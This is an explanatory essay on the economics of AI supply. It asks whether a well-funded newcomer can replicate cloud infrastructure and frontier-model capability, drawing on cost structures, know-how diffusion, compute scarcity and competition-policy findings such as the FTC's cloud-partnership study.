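# Cloud Infrastructure and Frontier AI Models: Which Inputs Can Be Replicated and Which Cannot

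## Cloud infrastructure, frontier models and what goes into each

Cloud infrastructure is computing capacity that its owner rents out over the internet. It consists of halls of computers, the power and cooling that keep them running, and the software through which customers use them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series have all included such models. Training one takes a great deal of computing capacity, so both businesses need some of the same inputs, above all chips, electricity and money. But a company can be in one business and barely in the other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies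 such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

### The layers of supply

Economists describe the supply of AI as a stack of markets in which firms in each layer buy from those in the layers below. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), of the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and applications. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats the stack as a production function, a rule that links inputs to output. A deployed model requires a trained model and the computing power to run it. The trained model requires computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power requires chips, and the chips and the buildings that house them require electricity.

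Accelerators are chips specialised for AI calculation. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known; Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Each accelerator combines logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, with very fast memory. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the two. Because accelerators differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

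A data centre houses the accelerators, links them so that thousands can work on one job, and keeps them from overheating. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that its total power draw is roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, the wider cluster and the building add overheads. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. The site, the shell and the power supply therefore cost less, but they are not necessarily quicker to complete. OpenAI reported using about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the later figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

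Cloud software lets outside customers rent a data centre's machines. It assigns machines to customers, stores their data, isolates customers from one another and bills them. The few largest providers, which have very large cloud businesses worldwide, are called hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market, according to Akimitsu's figures. Newer companies such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips and offer few other services.

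The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that the three big cloud companies, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They rent some of it to outside developers, give some to their own AI labs, and use some for products such as search and ad targeting. Epoch AI does not know which of these uses is the largest. In a separate analysis, it estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Cloud companies therefore have many AI customers who are not training frontier models, although the leading developers' share of capacity has been growing.

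A frontier model runs on cloud infrastructure and consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other software. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access through their own products or through a programming interface that other companies build on. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and run the weights, but usually do not release the training data.

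Some companies own several successive layers, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs accelerators, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and uses it in its search engine. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found in a February 2026 bulletin that large American technology firms operate across every layer, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*.

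### How developers make a frontier model

To build a frontier model, developers first collect an immense amount of text, code, images and other material, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and put the rest into a usable format. They then pre-train the model. For a language model, this usually means repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Pre-training produces a base model, which contains broad information but is not yet much use as an assistant. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed.

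Post-training refines the base model. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good work and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code runs. Automatic checks let developers repeat this training on a very large scale. Bengio and colleagues write that post-training uses less computing power than pre-training but much more labour, although artificially generated data now replaces some of that labour. They also report that capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they answer.

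Before the final training run, a developer has to experiment to find out which architecture, data mixture and training method work at scale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6 per cent of the about $5 billion it spent on computing power for research and development in 2024. They made the same calculation for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings, and got 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

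These shares have wide error bars, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. They also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of computation is probably higher. Still, three companies of very different sizes show the same pattern. Most of what a developer spends on research computing goes towards learning what works, so a rival who could get that knowledge some other way might avoid much of that spending.

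Once the model is finished, the developer runs it for users, which is called inference. Every question uses computing power. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but makes each answer more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, whereas research and training had taken the larger share in 2024.

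### One-off costs and recurring costs

A fixed cost stays the same however many customers a company has. A marginal cost is the cost of serving one more. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, sort the costs of a foundation model accordingly: a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost each time someone adapts the model to a new field, and a low marginal cost for inference. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the marginal cost and *q* the number of customers, then

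average cost per customer = *F*/*q* + *c*.

A hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to develop and $5 a year to run for each customer would have an average first-year cost per customer of $105 with 10 million customers, but only $10 with 200 million. These economies of scale favour companies that already have many customers. The same development cost also covers many markets, since one model can write code, plan holidays and check contracts.

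Company spending fits this picture fairly well. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. A small developer has to pay for its model long before it has many users to serve. Over the first nine months of that year, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing power for research and development and $38 million on inference. Z.ai, which had only $27 million of revenue in the first half of the year, spent $183 million and $9 million, a ratio of about twenty to one.

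Training is a fixed cost, but developers incur it repeatedly. OpenAI released six updates to GPT-4 in under eighteen months after its launch in March 2023, and a developer that stops training will soon be selling an outdated product. SiliconANGLE (2026) therefore argues that training is no longer a research expense but part of the cost of goods sold, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic report profitability both with and without it. The economists' classification of training as a fixed cost is right for pricing one more query, because the query does not cause any training, but SiliconANGLE's is closer to the truth for judging whether a company can stay in the market for five years.

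Inference carries a fixed cost as well as a marginal one, because a developer has to reserve capacity years before it knows how many queries will come. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, lists seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion. Tully reports that about 70 per cent of that is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion of computing costs, a comfortable margin as long as demand keeps up.

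Infrastructure also has both up-front and ongoing costs. The owner pays for construction and chips at the start, then for electricity, staff and maintenance for as long as the site runs, and has to replace the chips as faster ones appear.

### Three meanings of "substitutable"

Writers who disagree about whether an input can be "replicated" sometimes mean different things by the word. One meaning is switching supplier. Anthropic has contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, among others, so no single company supplies everything it needs. Another is building the input oneself instead of buying it. Anthropic has done this only in part. It has begun to buy some chips and pay for equipping dedicated data centres, which other companies will operate. A third is using more of one input in place of another. Korinek and Vipra give two examples. Synthetic data lets a developer use more computing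 power and less human-made data, and good engineers can make training more efficient, so that the same result takes less computing power.

A company may be able to buy an input from many suppliers, or produce it itself, and still be unable to do without it. Electricity, for example, has many suppliers, and a company can build its own power plant, but no research can make a data centre run without power.

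Economists measure the replacement of one input by another with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent, with output held constant. An example:

If researchers' pay rises by 10 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and developers respond by using 10 per cent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. It is 0 if developers keep the ratio the same.

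The elasticity of substitution determines how far money can make up for a shortage. In the standard model, which holds this elasticity constant, adding computing power to a fixed team of researchers eventually hits a ceiling if the value is below one. If the value is above one, there is no ceiling, and a company with enough chips could in principle get by with very few people.

A cheap input can also be a serious obstacle. Akimitsu points out that when the price of an input rises slightly, the cost of the product rises in proportion to that input's share of total cost. Gallium, a metal that some chips require and that comes almost entirely from China, is a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise would barely make the chip more expensive. But if the supply stops and nothing can replace gallium, production of those chips stops too. The cost of an input is therefore a poor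 guide to whether a newcomer can do without it.

### The inputs

The table sets out the inputs that the argument is about and which of the two businesses needs each one.

| Input | What it covers | Cloud infrastructure | Model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Accelerators and their memory | Yes, usually as owner | Yes, rented or owned |
| Sites and power | Land, buildings, cooling, grid connection or generators | Yes | Indirectly, through rented capacity, unless the developer builds its own |
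| Cloud software | Programs that share machines among customers, store data and control access | Yes | In part: mainly the tools that keep thousands of chips working on one job |
| Data | Text, code, images, human feedback, synthetic examples | No | Yes |
| Researchers | People who design models and training methods | Few; it needs engineers who build and run data centres | Yes |
| Know-how | Experience, often unpublished, of what works at scale | Yes, in building and operating | Yes, in training |
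| Capital | Money to pay for the rest before revenue arrives | Yes | Yes |

The inputs depend on one another. Korinek and Vipra observe that researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and benefit from working alongside other good researchers. A newcomer therefore often has to pay a premium to hire researchers away from the market leaders, and may need chips before it can hire them.

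Writers disagree about which of these inputs a newcomer with enough money can duplicate, how long that takes, and whether the answer differs between the cloud and the model. The newsletter writer benn writes in *This is why we can't have nice things* that a good model is hard to develop, but a cloud provider is much harder to build. Joshi (2026), in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, expects the advantage to pass from the model to the balance sheet behind it once language models become commodities. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack*, however, that developers will probably escape being mere suppliers of models by moving into products that customers find hard to leave.

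## The view that infrastructure can be bought but a frontier model cannot

A company that wants a data centre can hire contractors who have built one before and order accelerators, networking and cooling equipment from suppliers who also sell to its rivals. It can also rent capacity instead of building. The capacity it gets does much the same work as anyone else's. Anthropic, for example, rents from several suppliers at once, so more than one of them has suitable machines. Computing capacity also has something like a going rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

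A company cannot simply buy the ability to make a frontier model. It can pay to use somebody else's model or download an open-weight one, but neither gives it the means to do the next round of research. For that it needs people who can judge which small experiments will still work in a far larger run, methods that the leading developers do not publish, and the habits and internal software that a team builds up over many runs. It can hire some of the people, but nobody sells all of these things together. On this view, a rich newcomer could have a first-rate data centre within a few years and still not have a first-rate model.

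Few writers defend both halves of this argument. Amodei comes closest, having told Patel that "Cloud is very undifferentiated. Models are more differentiated than cloud." He says Claude, GPT and Gemini differ in style and even in which kinds of coding they do well. But he thinks the cloud business is hard to enter. It has three or perhaps four main companies because running one takes so much capital and skill, and he expects AI to end up with about the same number. An investor who put $100 billion into a new cloud company would also be betting that it could do everything else the established ones have learned to do. Amodei is describing a service whose customers can easily switch supplier, not one that a newcomer can easily build. Differentiation doesn't prove that models are hard to replicate either, since restaurants differ a great deal and people open new ones all the time.

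Others defend only the claim that a frontier model cannot be bought. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview published by CMSWire that a "deep and rich research bench" lets the company pursue scaling and new architectures at the same time. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes newer developers, including Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, that say talent, not computing power, sets them apart. By contrast, benn thinks a cloud provider is harder to build than a frontier model. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*, reports that the technology analyst Benedict Evans sees models becoming commodities. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

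### Appropriability and complementary assets

In 1986 the economist David Teece used two concepts to explain whether the profits from an innovation go to the company that made it, an imitator, or a third company that owns something both of them need.

Appropriability is the extent to which a firm can keep others from using what it learns. Patents, copyright, secrecy and confidentiality agreements all help, as does knowledge that is hard to pass on. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to turn an innovation into something customers will pay for, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. An innovator can get generic assets from many suppliers and keep most of the profit. Specialised assets have few substitutes, so their owners can ration access or demand a large share of the profit. Synthetic insulin shows how much complementary assets can matter, since Eli Lilly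 and Novo Nordisk still dominate that market more than twenty years after their formulation patents expired.

Applied to AI, the two concepts give four possible answers to where the lasting barrier lies:

| | Anyone with money can get computing capacity | A few companies control computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals soon learn the methods** | Neither is a lasting barrier | Infrastructure is the barrier |
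| **Rivals cannot easily learn the methods** | Know-how is the barrier | Both are barriers, and their owners bargain over the profit |

The view that money can buy the infrastructure but not the model belongs at the bottom left. It requires both tight appropriability and generic infrastructure, and each condition needs its own evidence.

### Craft knowledge and the Llama leak

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's scheme to generative AI and find that patents give foundation models little protection. Google researchers openly published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in 2017. Much machine-learning research may be too abstract to patent, and the field moves faster than patent examiners. The underlying statistics and computer science are taught at universities.

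But training a large model also takes knowledge that Azoulay and colleagues compare to craft. Experienced people develop a feel for which architecture, data processing and settings will work, and for how to handle oddities in the data. They learn this by trial and error and cannot easily write it down. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Azoulay and colleagues draw a parallel with recombinant DNA research, where the science was open to everyone, but for many years the technique spread only as fast as its pioneers could train others in person. A developer can also keep its model's weights, exact training data and fine-tuning methods secret. The economists conclude, guardedly, that AI pioneers do benefit from tight appropriability, meaning that they can protect their innovations from imitation and profit from them.

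Azoulay and colleagues do not expect this to keep rivals out for long, so they disagree with the view that know-how is the barrier. They expect engineers' knowledge to spread as skilled engineers become less scarce and change jobs. Their main evidence is the leak of Meta's Llama model. In early 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. By the economists' count, 30 per cent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced by the end of that year built on Llama or its direct descendants.

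The leak is good evidence that secrecy about weights can fail, but weak evidence about accumulated know-how. The groups that adapted Llama started from a finished model, and Meta still had the people and the chips to make the next version. The detailed log books that Meta published in 2022 on how it had trained a model called OPT are more telling. A developer can evidently write down some of its know-how if it wants to.

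What keeps newcomers out, according to Azoulay and colleagues, is control of six complementary assets:

- the computing environment
- the capacity to serve users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- non-public training data
- the feedback that a model's users generate

The economists predict a highly concentrated market in which most newcomers build applications on other companies' models. Computing comes first on their list of six assets, and they cite Meta's plan for 350,000 H100 chips, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Only the first two assets are infrastructure. Established developers build up the other four largely by making and running models, so much of the argument would apply as well to OpenAI as to a cloud company. The economists also acknowledge that cheaper training methods may make these assets less valuable, and that the most important ones may not exist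 yet.

### The organisation that makes the next model

In a newer form of the argument, a newcomer would have to replicate the organisation that keeps producing new models, rather than any particular model. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts most of what sceptics say about models as commodities. The best open-weight models catch up with a leading model in three or four months, and the price of any given capability falls roughly tenfold a year. But Nicolas puts the median release cycle of Anthropic and OpenAI at eight weeks, so if a rival takes sixteen weeks to match a model, its maker will have released two more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the same pattern: "the gap resets every release cycle".

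Customers pay more for the newest models. Nicolas uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. In October 2026, a million tokens (fragments of text) cost an average of $0.52 from closed models, 6.2 times the $0.084 average for open-weight ones. Closed models supplied about 30 per cent of the paid tokens but took 72 per cent of the money. Nicolas also cites estimates that Anthropic keeps 65 to 85 per cent of its revenue after the direct costs of providing its service, a higher margin than sellers of a true commodity earn.

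Nicolas draws a stronger conclusion from the trend than it supports. The premium rose from 4.3 times in January to 6.2 times in October only because open-weight prices fell by 70 per cent while closed ones fell by 57 per cent. In dollars, the gap per million tokens shrank from $0.93 to about $0.44. OpenRouter's customers are also not typical. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, most people who use Claude probably do not go through OpenRouter.

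Corporate spending is better evidence. By Nicolas's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86 per cent of what companies spend on AI, up from 67 per cent a year earlier. Neither owns much of the hardware it uses, so owning infrastructure has not been necessary for leading the market. But both had help. Sequoia Capital pairs OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon in its description of the five companies that had seemed to be the finalists in the race. A newcomer without backing from a large cloud company might find computing capacity much harder to get.

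The steady lag is also a problem for the claim that the organisation is scarce. If followers stay about four months behind, they are improving their models as fast as the leaders are, though they have not overtaken them. Either they too have organisations that can keep producing the next model, or they depend on the leaders' work.

The leaders may stay in front partly because they use their best models before anyone else can. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as calling the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux said that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. By mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays in OpenAI's research organisation for every human workday. Anthropic is relying on something similar. Mowshowitz (2026),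 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

If this works, a small lead could grow. But Amodei told Patel that it might eventually erase leads instead, because once models can produce other models, the ability to make them could spread through the whole economy and leave no company with a lasting advantage in anything. Much would depend on how long developers keep their best models to themselves.

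### When researchers move and methods leak

Anthropic's own history is the obvious objection to the argument from know-how. Amodei helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and left at the end of 2020, along with colleagues who became Anthropic's co-founders. At a March 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that the company held back its first Claude model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within about two years, people who had left one developer had a competing model. Know-how may not be for sale as a package, but a team can take much of it with them when they leave.

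Some of this knowledge can be transferred without a team. Amodei said at the same event that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. Unlike tacit knowledge, such a secret is very easy to copy, even though the experiments needed to discover it may be expensive.

Rivals can also work out a method without inside information. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others know that it is worth the effort. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

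Supporters of this view reply that a copied method still has to work at scale. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a new model. Epoch AI supposes that this might take three months, during which the leader would make further progress. Usually the rival also has to find out which details of the method matter. MiniMax and Z.ai presumably borrow whatever they can from the leaders, yet they still use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs.

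Large training runs also produce problems of their own. TIMEWELL's account of a discussion among the people who built GPT-4.5 describes several separate faults that all came from one rarely used piece of code in a basic function. The team had ranked that explanation as the least likely. A written description of the training method would not have helped anyone find the cause.

Hiring has limits too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and people who have worked together for some time, so a researcher who moves may achieve less at the new employer. Leading labs can also hire from followers, and higher pay makes this easier than the reverse. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

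All this makes copying slow, but not impossible. When GPT-4 was still the leading model, a guest on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, predicted that open-source developers would struggle to surpass it because so much of what went into it could only be learned through long experiment. When DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, less than two years after GPT-4 came out, R1 ranked second among the 105 models Epoch AI was tracking.

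The delay consists largely of experiments and training runs, which require computing power, so some of the leaders' know-how may come from having had more machines to learn on. Cases like these cannot separate the effect of know-how from that of computing power. Statistical estimates of developers' know-how, or the models that Microsoft and Amazon have built for themselves, are a better test. Epoch AI, which supplies much of the reply, thinks computing power matters more. It doubts that better methods, copied or original, could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

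## The view that computing power is the lasting barrier

If developers acquire know-how largely by running experiments on big machines, newcomers may mainly lack the machines. People who hold this view think that good ideas in AI usually spread quickly, whereas very large clusters are slow to copy. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs roughly $45 billion, including chips, and takes one to two years to build. A company that already has one can copy a newcomer's invention and use it on a scale that the newcomer cannot match in time.

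### How the owners of computing power absorb inventions

Suppose a start-up finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power and matches the leading models with it. Within six months, the leaders have worked out the method and used it to train new models on clusters fifty times the size of the start-up's. If the method gives better results with more computing power, as most successful methods have, the leaders' models are now well ahead. Even with unlimited money, the start-up needs another year or more to get a comparable cluster. The outcome depends on whether it takes longer to copy a method or to assemble the machines needed to take full advantage of it.

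The argument is that computing power is necessary for a frontier model, not that it is sufficient, so the failure of a company with plenty of chips but poor researchers would not refute it.

Reasoning models are the usual example. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and every leading developer soon had a reasoning model. Narayanan and Kapur write that the main advances in model development, including reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power while they answer, have proceeded in "near-lockstep". Copying seems to be quick. But OpenAI already had a lot of computing power, so the episode doesn't show the owners of computing power taking over an outsider's invention. If anything, DeepSeek gained ground on companies with many more chips.

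A newcomer may also be able to get machines faster than this view implies. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Such an attempt costs far more now, and renting is no longer an easy way to avoid the wait for machines. By spring 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

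The owners also have to want the invention. Corrigan (2025) recounts in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that AT&T invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of damaging its telephone business. A search company might likewise hesitate to scale up a method that threatened its search business. But AT&T had a monopoly, and if an AI company held back, a competitor would probably go ahead.

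### Why high fixed costs might leave room for only a few firms

Korinek and Vipra reach a similar conclusion from the cost structure of foundation models. Spreading a model's large fixed cost over many customers gives economies of scale, and spreading it over many fields, from law to programming, gives economies of scope. Both advantages grow with the fixed cost, which has been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold a year.

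A simple version of the argument shows why this might squeeze firms out. Let *M* be what customers pay all developers in a year, minus the cost of serving them, and let *F* be what one developer has to spend in a year to stay at the frontier. The largest number of developers that can all break even is then

*n* = *M*/*F*.

If *M* is $60 billion and *F* is $10 billion, the market has room for six firms. If *F* then triples while *M* doubles, it has room for four. If *F* keeps growing faster than *M*, the market eventually becomes a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

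Korinek and Vipra do not predict that it will go that far. They point out that *M* grows too, as models become more useful, and that nobody knows which will grow faster. *M* may have grown faster recently. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold in a year, while the leading labs' computing capacity has roughly tripled. If the whole market grew like Anthropic, it would have room for more developers. Patel instead concludes that a business whose revenue grows so much faster than its main input must have very strong economies of scale. Anthropic's growth alone cannot show that *M* is growing faster, since some of that revenue may have been taken from rivals.

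So far, the number of competitors has risen. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts eight developers whose models offer the best quality available at their price, up from two about three years earlier, and notes that a model usually keeps such a position for only a few months.

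Korinek and Vipra think this competition could still end as it did for many digital platforms, which competed at a loss for years until only one or a few were left. They concede that one of the forces behind that pattern is much weaker here. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. But they also describe a feedback loop that platforms never had, in which the developer with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one.

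### Data alongside computing power

Marty and Warin (2025) argue in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* that high-quality data and computing power, rather than talent or new architectures alone, have become the decisive assets. They call these inputs "quasi-essential facilities". In European competition law, an essential facility is one that a rival cannot operate without. If a rival lacks a quasi-essential facility, it can still operate, but its product will be noticeably worse and attract fewer customers.

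The weaker term fits DeepSeek, which made a strong model with limited resources. Marty and Warin accept that its efficient design narrowed the gap with the established companies. But they think such designs only slightly reduce the need for computing power and leave the advantages of scale in place. A company with a huge cluster can adopt the same design too.

Marty and Warin probably overstate how much scale achieves. They write that ten times as much data or computing power can bring a disproportionate improvement in performance, but published scaling laws show that each further tenfold increase in training compute reduces a model's prediction error by less than the one before. These diminishing returns mean that a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power is not ten times worse off, though a bigger cluster may still pay for itself because a small reduction in error can be worth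 a great deal to customers. Marty and Warin also report the opposing view of Abbott and Marar, who argue that open data, synthetic data and smaller, well-targeted models let start-ups compete.

Marty and Warin add a geographical argument to the debate. The capacity to train frontier models is concentrated in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, so a government that wants a national developer has to bring in computing power as well as researchers.

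### Companies that own several layers

Competition authorities worry less about the size of clusters than about who owns them. A company that owns a cloud, a model and a popular product can give its own lab the first call on scarce chips, then make its own model the default in its office software. Economists call it foreclosure when a company cuts rivals off from an input or from customers in this way. The OECD lists the risks for each layer:

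| Layer | What favours established firms | Main risks to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | High fixed costs, long development times, costly switching | Dependence on a few suppliers; preferential access for large or integrated buyers |
| Cloud infrastructure | Heavy capital needs, economies of scale, customers who rarely move | Cloud companies use bundles, special prices or foreclosure to extend their power into AI |
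| Data | Exclusive deals, feedback from users | Newcomers cannot get good enough data to train competitive models |
| Foundation models | High fixed costs, feedback from users, AI that helps to improve itself, reputation | A few lasting leaders; selective access to the best models; ties to clouds and products |
| Applications | Network effects, switching costs, default settings | One product takes over a use; owners of lower layers extend their dominance; customers cannot leave |

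The OECD describes these as risks and says that whether concentration harms competition needs further analysis, including of how companies behave. Corrigan is more alarmed, writing that the established technology companies can already "pick winners and losers in the AI market". Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing models may all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. The OECD's eight developers could therefore be less independent than they look.

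Integration also has benefits. Korinek and Vipra note that when two separate companies each add a profit margin, the customer pays both, so a merged company may charge less. The merged company also has less reason to fear that a supplier will raise prices once it has designed its product around that supplier's chips.

Owners of computing power don't always shut rivals out. Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, according to Dwarkesh, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with both, so it evidently expects to earn more by renting out the machines than by withholding them. Google's price is about $11 per GPU per hour, roughly twice the going rate for short-term rental, so even Google, which designs its own chips and runs one of the largest clouds, is short of capacity.

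### Partnerships between clouds and developers

A cloud company can tie itself to an AI developer without buying it. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to provide information about three such partnerships. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

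The cloud companies received equity and rights to some of the developers' revenue. To varying degrees, they also gained exclusivity, a say in decisions, and access to the developers' intellectual property and financial data. The developers got discounted computing power but had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on the investor's services, three quarters of the cash comes back as revenue. The cloud company must pay to provide those services, but it keeps its whole stake.

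FTC staff named three things to watch:

- Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing power, and the partnerships could make skilled engineers harder to hire.
- The developers might find it difficult to change cloud.
- The cloud companies might use what they learned from their partners to build competing models.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

The second worry has proved smaller than it looked, at least for these two developers. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and warned that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic now each rent from several companies, though a developer with less revenue would have had less bargaining power. The cloud companies still profit from the arrangement. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues,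 2026) attributes a rise of about two percentage points in the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business in one quarter mainly to customers' spending on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models.

The FTC released the study three days before the Biden administration ended. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*. Andrew Ferguson, who succeeded her a few days later, supported the report only in part, in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the study's significance uncertain in its *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025).

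Regulators have since turned to related questions. The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). Britain's competition authority may designate Microsoft as having strategic market status, which would bring closer regulation. Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog* that this case concerns business software.

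### Does scarce computing power keep profits high?

In *AI Value Capture* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Nishball, Patel and Cheang estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent in the first months of 2026. They do not expect competition to bring it down, because customers will pay more for the best model and because computing power is scarce. A company normally cuts its price to win its rivals' customers, but a developer whose machines are already fully used has no capacity to sell them. As long as every leading developer is in that position, each can charge according to what the work is worth to the customer.

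On this account, developers collect the profit from scarcity even though they rent most of their machines, because Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC have not raised their prices to match. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that the profit goes to TSMC, Nvidia and the makers of memory chips. They add that Nvidia and the hyperscalers hold multi-year supply contracts that a new entrant could not replicate in a reasonable time. Whoever collects the profit, a newcomer has to wait behind existing customers for supply.

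Dwarkesh thinks computing power could become much more expensive. If an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it ought to rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the going rate. A newcomer without revenue could hardly bid against companies that earn that much from each chip. Expensive computing power would also favour the best model. If a weaker model needs two hours on a chip for a job that the leading model does in one, the leading model saves its user $2 when chips rent for $2 an hour and $20 when they rent for $20. Its developer can therefore charge a much larger premium at the higher price.

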